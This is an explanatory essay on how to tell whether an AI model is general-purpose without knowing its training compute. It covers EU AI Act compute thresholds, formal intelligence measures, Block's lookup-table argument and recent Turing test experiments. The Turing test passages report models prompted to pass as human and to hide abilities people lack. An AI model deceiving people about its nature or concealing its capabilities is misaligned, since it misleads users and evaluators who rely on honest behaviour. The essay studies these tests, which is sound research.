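# Identifying general-purpose AI without knowing its training compute, and what counts as evidence of general intelligence

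## Why compute is used to identify general-purpose AI, and where it falls short

General-purpose AI can do many different kinds of task competently, whereas most earlier AI programs, such as chess engines, did only one. A large language model, a program that has learned to predict text by training on a very large amount of it, can translate a contract and debug a spreadsheet, though nobody built it specifically for either task. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. To decide which models count as general-purpose, the European Commission, which enforces this part of the law, first looks at how much computation was used to train them.

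Outsiders often cannot see how much compute was used to train a model. They can usually give the model tasks and look at its answers, but it is not obvious how well those answers show whether the model is general-purpose.

A system is general-purpose if it can do many distinct tasks acceptably well. To be generally intelligent, it must also be able to learn and do what people can. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though definitions differ. A model can easily be general-purpose without being generally intelligent. In law the reverse is also possible, because the EU AI Act's definition of a "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. A laboratory could therefore build an AGI that would not count as a general-purpose AI model while it was used only for internal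 experiments.

### Counting the arithmetic

A language model contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values. The training program feeds in text, and the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The program then works backwards through the model and slightly adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. Training compute is the total number of multiplications and additions in this process, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

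Nobody has to log every operation to get the total. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition on the forward pass, and the backward pass costs roughly twice as much as the forward one. Two plus four makes six, so:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) uses eight real but unnamed models as examples. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²), or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

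The formula suits "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. A company can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they reached. Training Model B, an image generator, took 200,000 chip-hours on processors capable of 300 trillion operations a second. Assuming they ran at half of peak speed, that comes to about 10²³ FLOP. The Commission accepts either method and tolerates an error of 30 per cent.

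### What the law asks for

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into a variety of downstream products. The definition contains no numbers. It includes models trained on large amounts of data by self-supervision, where the correct answers come from the data itself (such as the next word in a text), but it does not require that kind of training.

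*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre, compares the article with the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law that guide how courts read it. Two of the recitals give different criteria. Under Recital 97, the definition should be based on a model's "key functional characteristics", meaning what it can do. Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained with a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should count as general.

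The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 turned the size marker into a compute threshold. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. The Commission chose 10²³ because that is typical for a one-billion-parameter model trained on a lot of data. The consultation draft had proposed 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts. The Commission says it raised the threshold because the smaller models among its draft examples came from academics and non-profits doing research, and so did not represent what the Act is for.

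The compute threshold and Recital 98's marker of one billion parameters can give different results, even for the Commission's own eight examples. Model A has 3.8 billion parameters, well above the marker, but its training compute falls short of 10²³ FLOP. Model C has only 600 million parameters, but it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which brought its compute to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, above the threshold. Judged by parameter count, A is general-purpose and C is doubtful, while compute gives the opposite result.

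Neither number is decisive, because the European Commission excludes models above the threshold that lack generality and includes models below it that have it. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that only transcribes speech well meets the criterion but does not count as general-purpose. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the criterion as "not an absolute rule". Compute therefore provides a first guess, but the legal answer depends on what the model can do, and the Commission has given no procedure for determining that. It considers a list of the necessary capabilities infeasible, though a footnote leaves open that it may later take benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) into account, "if deemed appropriate".

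People confuse this threshold with a second one, which is a hundred times higher. Above that second threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act itself presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", on the assumption that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Providers of such models must also test them for these risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact warrant it.

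The 10²³ criterion seems to have come through 2026 unchanged. The Act did not: the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the amending regulation that the EU adopted that year, largely because technical standards and national governance were running late. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from the end of July, still gives 10²³ as the current figure. The other threshold is under more strain. In April Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite urging from experts and EU governments. Meanwhile the stakes have gone up. The Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, and Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's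 first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August. (The AI Office is the Commission department that does this work.)

### Why regulators like the number

One advantage of compute over behavioural tests is that a company knows how much a model will use before there is a model to test, because engineers plan a training run around a budget of chips and tokens. The Act can therefore require a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10²⁵, even if training has months to run.

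Training compute is also a single number, which even a small firm can calculate in an afternoon from quantities it already tracks. The Commission gives this as a reason for choosing compute, since many companies have to check whether the rules cover them. Compute also leaves less room for dispute than a test of whether a model performs a task "competently", because disagreements about chip-hours can be checked against invoices.

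### Where it goes wrong

The European Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". The simplest problem is that a model can use a lot of compute and still be narrow. The Commission's guidelines give several examples of models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP for a single task, such as upscaling images, forecasting weather or writing songs. The guidelines also require that a model be able to generate language, images or video, which excludes the weather model but not the song generator, because singing words counts as producing speech. Someone therefore has to look at what the song generator can do.

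It is harder to notice when a threshold misses a general model, and better training methods make this more likely. When researchers find a way to reach the same ability with fewer operations, models that would once have exceeded a fixed threshold can fall below it. Compute used for research into more efficient training does not count towards a model's total either, because that research improves the model only through what people learned from it. Both thresholds therefore become less accurate over time. The 10²⁵ threshold was meant to pick out the most advanced models, but it includes more of the others as training budgets grow. As methods improve, more general models fall below the 10²³ threshold, which was meant to include them all.

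Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, opens a wider gap. The Commission's list of compute that a provider may leave out includes whatever went into training the parent model. Take an invented case: a company trains a model of 3 billion parameters on a trillion tokens written by a much larger one. The student's own training comes to 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × 10¹², or 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, less than a fifth of the threshold. The parent may have taken a thousand times as much. Some of what that bought is now in the student, and the student's count does not show it. (The work of generating the trillion tokens is a separate matter. It counts towards the cumulative total for systemic risk unless the text is public, whereas for ordinary models the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters.)

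Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses after training. A model can write out pages of intermediate reasoning before it answers, or a developer can run it fifty times and keep the best attempt. Both methods can raise performance a good deal without changing the model's parameters, as can tools and surrounding software. Burden and colleagues therefore argue that anyone judging a model's generality should consider the systems people can build around it.

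Training compute is still a useful guide when comparing models that developers built in the same year with similar methods, since those trained with more compute tend to be more capable. It is less reliable for comparing models from different years or made with different methods, and a rule written in 2025 will mostly apply to such models.

### Who has to judge without it

Outsiders often do not know a model's training compute. When the guidelines came out, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks models, had counted at least 201 models that had used 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that possibly had. Epoch AI therefore could not determine whether more than a third of the 327 candidates had reached that level.

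A regulator may not know a model's training compute if the company has not declared the model, or has declared it as something narrower. A buyer almost never knows it. The documentation that the Act requires for authorities covers computational resources, but on the European Commission's description, the separate file for companies building on a model covers only its intended tasks, architecture, inputs and outputs, and training data. The Commission has planned for one case of missing compute figures, which arises when a company modifies someone else's model. The company takes on the duties of a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute, but it may have no way to learn what the original used. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, for a model with systemic risk, the company then uses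 a third of the legal threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP instead, and nobody has to test the model.

A monitor of an international agreement would probably have the least information, because a state that breached the agreement would want to hide its training runs. No such monitor exists yet, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a Politico report that Finland and Norway lead an initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety, with 20 other signatory countries and EU backing.

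How much these judges can find out depends on their access. With black-box access, the most limited kind, an examiner can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights (the parameters' values), the training data or the compute. Any paying customer has this access, and the monitor might have to pose as one. White-box access adds the weights, which anyone can get by downloading an open model. An examiner can count the parameters from the weights but not the training tokens, which are the other half of the formula, and Models A and C show how badly parameters alone can mislead.

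Regulators can demand more access. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate systemic risk, and may request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A draft of the procedural rules also covered weights and hosting infrastructure, as reported in MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models*. The fullest level of access is what the AI Office calls embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, a November 2026 notice for a workshop the following January, describes this as giving independent outside evaluators "employee-like access" to a provider's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. These evaluators could presumably ask staff how much compute the training run used. Identifying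 general-purpose AI is harder with only black-box access, and a method that works at that level also works for evaluators with more access.

### Earlier attempts to define generality by what a system does

Before the Act settled on its wording, several people tried to define general-purpose AI without using compute. The Council of the EU's 2022 draft covered any system that its provider intended to perform "generally applicable functions" such as image recognition or translation. In *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) objected that this might include methods as simple as linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. They cited a survey in which 45 per cent of EU start-ups said their systems were general-purpose under the draft and another 13 per cent were not sure. They then compared four ways to improve on the draft's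 definition.

One approach is to make an official list of tasks and call a system general-purpose if it can do, say, ten of them. But the count depends on how finely the list divides tasks. A US government database of occupations has 19,500 task statements, or about 300 if one uses its broader groupings, and the longer version treats "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them as two tasks. A developer who wants to avoid the rules also has a reason to limit its system to nine tasks. Another approach is to measure how well the system does each task. This would rule out a crude autocomplete program that could in theory write a whole report, but only a terrible one. However, somebody has to set a pass mark, and developers may misrepresent what their systems can do.

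Adaptability is a system's ability to pick up a new task from an instruction or a handful of examples. The paper's example is AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on the language model GPT-3, whose players found that the right prompts gave them access to all of GPT-3's abilities. A face-recognition program has no such wider abilities to find. The fourth approach, emergence, looks for abilities that appear only as a system grows, so that a model with 100 billion parameters can do things that one with a billion cannot. It is the weakest of the four for an outsider, because someone with only one model cannot see what a smaller version lacked. Uuk and colleagues concede that failing to observe emergence may not be enough to rule a system out as general-purpose.

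The definition in the Act's final text includes quantity ("a wide range") and performance ("competently"). It doesn't explicitly mention adaptability, which may be the most useful of the four to an examiner with only black-box access, because the examiner can make up a new task and see how the model handles it.

All of these approaches depend on what counts as one task, and El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, doubt that anyone can define this without being arbitrary. Suppose a social media company uses a language model to translate its users' messages. One could describe that use as "social media", "translation" or "next-token prediction". The broader the description, the more general-purpose the system looks, even though the system is the same. On the broadest description, they add, utilities that encrypt messages or package data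 would have to count as even more general-purpose. Weighing uses by money does not help. They point to a leaked document in which OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. By that standard, an investment firm's trading software would be more general than a language model.

They prefer to count the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, which is roughly the number of separate functions it offers. They admit this is not fully rigorous. A chat model, for example, offers one function that accepts any text, so it's still unclear whether to count one task or as many as there are questions to ask it.

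The objection seriously weakens any simple count of purposes or tasks. It is less of a problem for comparisons on a list that everyone has agreed on beforehand, because two models can be tested on the same tasks with the same pass marks, whatever those tasks are called. Burden and colleagues go further and propose measuring a few broad mental abilities instead of tasks. In both cases, somebody still has to choose what goes on the list and how much weight each item gets, and a different choice could change which models pass.

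## Formal definitions of general intelligence, and whether behaviour alone can satisfy them

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects definitions of intelligence from psychologists and computer scientists, reduces them to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turns that phrase into a formula. The formula covers roughly every possible task, so there is no need to argue over which tasks belong on a list.

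Legg and Hutter's formula depends only on what an agent does. They say they do "not care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside". If the formula worked in practice, an outsider with black-box access could therefore measure general intelligence directly.

### Scoring an agent on every possible task

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) gives the example of a chimpanzee with three buttons. A ball sits in one of three cells, and the chimpanzee gets a banana if it presses the matching button. It has to work out this rule from the bananas it receives. Chess and translation also fit this scheme, with a suitable rule for assigning rewards.

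Legg and Hutter add up an agent's results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and μ is one environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

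Because E is infinite, its members cannot all have equal weight. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves the weight for each extra bit of program length. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.

Legg and Hutter justify favouring simple environments by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers, but it gives 58 as the next one. An IQ test marks 58 as wrong, so it rewards people for choosing the simpler rule. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to justify the formula. Nothing guarantees that the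 tasks people care about have short descriptions.

The formula ranks simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would earn a high reward in one fairly complex environment and little anywhere else, so its Υ is very low. Legg and Hutter put it below a crude program that records which action has paid off after each observation and usually repeats the best one. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, ranks highest. It considers every environment consistent with what it has seen so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But a high Υ is not the same thing as AGI. Legg and Hutter don't know where humans would rank, and suggest they might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

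Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To be sure a program is the shortest for its job, one would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and there is no general method for identifying which ones.

The value also depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", used to measure program length. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. But the weights are powers of two, so a shift of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. One could design a language in which the one-bit program "1" means chess. Chess would then carry a weight of one half, all other environments together would carry at most the other half, and a Deep Blue that always won would earn at least half of the maximum score. Legg and Hutter accept that rankings can change with the reference machine.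 They propose using only simple ones and expect the effect on highly intelligent machines to be minor, but they concede that nobody has found an elegant solution. Even a measure that includes every task therefore depends on someone's choice of language, which sets the weights.

### Turning the definition into a test

Legg and Hutter suggest approximating Υ by generating environments at random, running the agent in each and weighting its scores by program length. Legg and Joel Veness later worked on such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011).

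Hernández-Orallo and Dowe think that sampling alone would make a poor test. The roughly 16 environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would get about 95 per cent of the weight, and very little can happen in environments that simple, so a genius who was bad at trivial tasks would score badly. Many other environments give the same reward whatever the agent does, so they cannot distinguish good agents from bad ones. Some would take so long to respond that the examiner might wait for years.

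Their alternative is the "anytime" test, which an examiner can stop at any moment for a rough score or continue for a better one. It uses only environments in which the agent can still affect its total reward, whatever it has done so far, and it limits the number of turns. It replaces K with the program's length plus the logarithm of its slowest response time. An examiner can calculate this because the time penalty rules out programs that run for too long. The test also adjusts its difficulty to the examinee and gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter's sum does.

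The prototype's designers concluded in *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) that it might still be universal, in the sense that any kind of subject could take it, but that it "does not measure intelligence properly". An earlier test by Hernández-Orallo had a similar problem. It asked people to continue series of letters such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), with difficulty graded by a computable version of complexity. People's scores correlated highly with their IQs, but specialised machine-learning programs turned out to do reasonably well on some ordinary IQ tests. Grading a test's difficulty mathematically does not ensure that only a generally intelligent system can pass it.

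### Counting what a system started with

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure. A developer can buy almost any amount of skill at a given task with enough training data or hand-written rules. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a stated range of tasks. Leaving out some details, his formula is:

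intelligence ≈ average of (skill × difficulty of generalising) ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

"Difficulty of generalising" weights tasks more heavily when they differ a lot from what the system practised on. Prior knowledge is the useful information the system started with, and experience is what it picked up while learning. Chollet also defines these quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can compute them exactly either.

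A more basic problem is that an outsider who sees only a model's answers cannot apply this definition. Suppose two models each solve 80 out of 100 logic puzzles, the first after practising on 500 similar puzzles and the second after practising on 50 million. By Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent, but their scores are the same. Knowing the training compute would not settle it, because a count of operations does not show what was in the training text. Applying Chollet's definition therefore requires more inside information than applying the compute threshold.

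The examiner can control part of the denominator. A newly invented puzzle was not in the training data, and the examiner decides how many worked examples to supply with it. But the model may have trained on a million puzzles built around the same idea, and the examiner cannot account for those. In their slides on *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), Hernández-Orallo and Dowe list this kind of ignorance among the main difficulties, since evaluation gets harder the less one knows about the examinee. Black-box tests can show how quickly a model learns something new from its current state, but not how much training it took to reach that state.

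### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that a machine with no intelligence could pass any finite test of behaviour. He was criticising the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and has to tell which is which.

A typist can enter only a finite number of strings of sentences in an hour. Block imagines a team going through all of them and recording every string that reads as a conversation in which one party responds sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the judge replies, the machine keeps only the conversations that begin with all three lines and picks again, repeating this process until the hour is up.

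This machine can respond sensibly to anything the judge types, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they are not evidence of his own ability. For a longer test, the team would record longer conversations. The argument also applies to a robot, because its cameras and microphones deliver a finite number of distinguishable signals in an hour. Block concludes that behaviour, however impressive, cannot logically guarantee intelligence, because it also matters how a system produces its answers.

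A list of every possible conversation would be enormous. Language models handle text as tokens. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and a conversation is 1,000 tokens long, or roughly 750 words, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, which is about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom could store an entire conversation, there would be too few atoms to store every possible sequence of 18 tokens.

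Most of these sequences are gibberish, but excluding them still leaves a huge number. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit of information per character, because readers can guess much of it in advance. At that rate, a conversation of 4,000 characters would have about 2⁴⁰⁰⁰, or 10¹²⁰⁴, plausible versions.

Block knew that his list was impossibly long, and he roughly estimated that an hour's conversation would require 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings. He argued that the machine needs only to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and one conceivable counterexample would refute such a claim. An examiner who wants evidence about machines that exist has less reason to worry about this counterexample.

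### Ruling out the list by its size

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber agrees with Block that passing the test does not logically guarantee intelligence. He defends the test by adding the condition that the machine must respond sensibly without needing storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A list of conversations fails this condition because its size grows exponentially. Shieber argues that an examiner can establish that a machine meets the condition just by talking to it.

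The examiner must choose the questions at random, because if the machine's makers knew them in advance, a short list of stored answers would be enough to pass. Suppose a machine can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations. The chance that it does well in more than three quarters of k randomly chosen conversations is less than e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand. A machine that keeps passing can therefore almost certainly handle at least half of all possible conversations, and a list of stored answers covering that many would still be exponentially long.

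Shieber then calculated how large a list the universe could hold. He assumed that every cube of space 10⁻³⁵ metres across could store one bit, in a universe 15 billion light years wide. That gives about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounded up to 10²⁰⁰. A list of that size could cover only about 670 characters of conversation, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if the estimate were too low by a thousand orders of magnitude, the list could not cover a five-minute conversation.

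A memorizing machine also has to retrieve its answers, and no signal travels faster than light. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates that this limits the longest test such a machine could pass to about 27 seconds, even at the same implausibly high storage density. At a more realistic one terabit per cubic centimetre, a machine with a radius of one mile could pass a test of at most 5.6 seconds.

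Block had anticipated this kind of objection too. He says that a ban on exponential growth is a condition on what happens inside the machine, so anyone who adds it has conceded that behaviour is not enough. Strictly speaking he is right, and Shieber admits that his argument needs an assumption about the physical world. But Shieber's limit applies to every machine that could exist, so the examiner can assume it without finding out anything about the machine being tested.

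A tighter limit would require information about the machine's internals. Pruss (2024), for example, proposes limiting a machine's memory to within an order of magnitude of a human's, to exclude rote answers. (Turing guessed that about 10⁹ bits would be enough to do well in his test.) To apply this limit, an examiner would have to know how much memory the machine has. Black-box access does not reveal this, and a developer could understate it.

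There is still good reason to want the tighter limit, because a real machine could mix stored answers with other methods. Block describes a hybrid that combines a relatively small store of conversations with tricks like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning them into questions. The laws of physics do not obviously rule out a hybrid that does as well as an ordinary, easily distracted person. Unpredictable questions make the stored answers less useful, but the examiner can't be sure by how much.

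Shieber's method also convinces only the person who asks the questions. Someone who reads the transcript later cannot know whether the examiner chose the questions at random or agreed on them with the developer beforehand. A regulator should therefore give more weight to tests it wrote and ran itself than to conversations or scores that a developer publishes.

Even a perfect result would show only that the machine generates its answers from something far smaller than a list of them, which falls short of establishing intelligence. Shieber claims only that Block's argument fails, and leaves open that another might succeed. Block himself describes a computer that calculates the path of every particle in your body and so types whatever you would have typed. This machine might not need exponential storage, but Block still thinks it is not intelligent. That intuition is much less convincing than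 his intuition about the list, because the computer reproduces everything that goes on in your brain. Block makes a similar claim about a robot that runs a simulation of your psychology, but he later told Shieber that that claim went too far.

A definition of intelligence can also take resources into account. Legg and Hutter's formula places no limits on an agent's inner workings, so a gigantic list and a small program that learns get the same score if they collect the same rewards. The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett, who compared definitions of AGI in 2025, treats intelligence as the ability to adapt with limited resources. He defines an AGI as an "artificial scientist", a system that can adapt as generally as a human scientist can. Block's list fails this definition because it never adapts. An outsider can look for some of what scientists do, such as testing a guess and revising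 it when the result is unexpected. But to judge how efficiently a system adapts, one has to know how much data and computation it used, and a model's price and response time give only a vague idea of that.

### Measuring generality instead

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues for dropping the question of intelligence. It identifies three assumptions behind tests meant to measure intelligence. "Generality" means that an AI system should do well across a wide range of tasks, "stability" that some fixed set of tasks is the right one to test, and "realism" that intelligence is a real property inside the system that explains its success. The paper keeps generality and rejects the other two.

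They illustrate the difference with three engineers who each build a robot for handball, badminton and polo. One trains it on all three sports. Another decides that only handball and badminton matter, and the resulting robot fails at polo. The third looks for a single "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and never finds one, because the sports make conflicting demands. The example shows that one can pursue generality without the other two assumptions, but it does not show that realism is false, because the authors stipulate that the demands conflict.

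Their other arguments are stronger. Scores that rise and fall together across tasks do not prove that a single ability produces them, because the tasks may have overlapping requirements. They also find that models with higher ARC-AGI scores do not reliably get higher ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because voters may prefer pleasant answers to clever ones.

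Dhar and colleagues define a model's generality as its average performance over tasks drawn from a distribution Q, which specifies how often each kind of task comes up. Anyone with black-box access to the model can estimate this average. Testing on 100 independent tasks instead of one makes the estimate about ten times as precise. Block's list of stored answers would get a perfect score if it answered well, which is a serious flaw in a measure of intelligence but not in a measure of generality. The EU AI Act's definition also doesn't depend on the method a model uses to perform its tasks.

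The weak point is Q, the sample of tasks. Dhar and colleagues say that an evaluator needs only to specify a diverse and representative sample, but people disagree about which samples qualify. Q plays the same role as the reference machine in Legg and Hutter's formula, and changing either can change how the models rank. But Q is explicit, so a regulator can publish it and a developer can object to it.

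An average can also hide which tasks a model fails. A model that fails only the hardest tasks may have the same average as one that fails some of the easiest. Dhar and colleagues therefore plot success against difficulty and measure how widely a model's successes spread along the scale. They take a small spread as a sign of generality, because it means that the model succeeds on the easier tasks and then declines cleanly. But their formula gives a model that does every task up to difficulty 4, and none harder, only an eighth of the generality of a model that stops at difficulty 1, because its successes cover a longer stretch of the scale and its spread is eight times as large. An examiner who used this measure would have to report separately how difficult a task each model can manage, since otherwise a model that could do only the easiest tasks would seem the most general.

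## Tests and wagers fixed in advance, from the Turing test to the ten-task bet

Anyone who scores a model on a sample of tasks has to defend the choice of sample. An older approach is to name one feat, or a short list of them, that supposedly only a generally intelligent system could manage, and wait for a machine to succeed. The tester doesn't need to know anything about how the machine was trained. But the approach works only if the feats require general intelligence, and machines have now managed enough of them for us to check whether they do.

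### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator sends typed questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. In the version most researchers now use, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

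The interrogator can ask about almost anything. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34957 and 70764. His imaginary player waits 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low. A machine that answered correctly at once would give itself away, so it has to hide abilities that people lack in order to win. Turing accepted that a machine might think in its own way and still lose, so he treated only a win as evidence of whether a machine thinks.

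Turing also predicted that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes. The organisers of a 2014 event treated this forecast as a pass mark and announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed after convincing a third of the judges that it was human. Goostman was not generally intelligent, and *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) attributes such successes partly to evading the judges' questions.

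### The three-party experiments

Two cognitive scientists, Jones and Bergen (2026), provide the best evidence on current models in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. They recruited 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side for up to five minutes, then said which was the person. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages.

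Some models received only a short prompt, which told them to convince the interrogator that they were human and gave some background on the game. Others also got the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and games of exactly 15 minutes, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5.

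The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Guessing would give 50.

| System | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26 | 47 | 38 | – |
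| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28 | 42 | 36 | – |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 | 17 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17 | 25 | 21 | – |

ELIZA, the 1960s keyword program, served as a control. A result near 50 per cent could mean that a machine is convincing, or just that the interrogators weren't paying attention. Since they usually spotted ELIZA, inattention can't explain the other results.

The direct comparison also makes this a stricter test than the researchers' earlier one, in which each judge talked to a single partner. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports that judges in that test took GPT-4 for a human 54 per cent of the time, but took real people for human 67 per cent of the time. In the three-party game, a machine can reach 50 per cent only by seeming at least as human as the people it competes with.

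The test is a poor way to identify general-purpose AI, though. GPT-4o can translate, write code and summarise contracts, yet without a persona it did no better than ELIZA, which can do none of these things. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) had already reported a similar result from a public online test, with pass rates of 22 per cent for ELIZA and 20 per cent for GPT-3.5. A regulator who relied on the test would have put a general-purpose model in the same class as ELIZA, which is a short list of rules.

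The transcripts help explain this. Interrogators made small talk in 61 per cent of the 2026 games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. Some picked ELIZA as the human because it was rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a participant was human. The persona helped largely because it made the models sound less capable.

### Longer games and other judges

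Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, dispute that a machine has passed. They object that five minutes is too short and that Turing never made 50 per cent the pass mark. They ran the game in a laboratory with no time limit, and interrogators identified GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, in 36 of 37 games. They also ran Turing's original game with a man and a woman, which almost nobody does. Interrogators were right in 16 of 37 games, so a machine has to match that figure of 43 per cent to pass.

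The paper suggests that short time limits may explain the earlier passes. Its own data give little support for this, because longer games were not significantly more or less likely to end in a correct answer. The prompt seems a likelier explanation. It told GPT-4-Turbo to answer in formal language, almost the opposite of the slangy persona that worked in San Diego, and the model was older too. By the 43 per cent standard, GPT-4.5 would have passed easily, since interrogators were right about it only 27 per cent of the time. GPT-5, at 41 per cent in the 15-minute games, would have roughly matched the men. (The comparison is loose, because the two teams used different interrogators and rules.)

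A Finnish experiment from May 2026 also counts against the time-limit explanation. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, which is much rarer than English in training data and differs a good deal between speech and writing. Games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes. Judges ended up right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. Their favourite clue was colloquial Finnish, which they took as a sign of a human in 23 exchanges, but they were right in only two.

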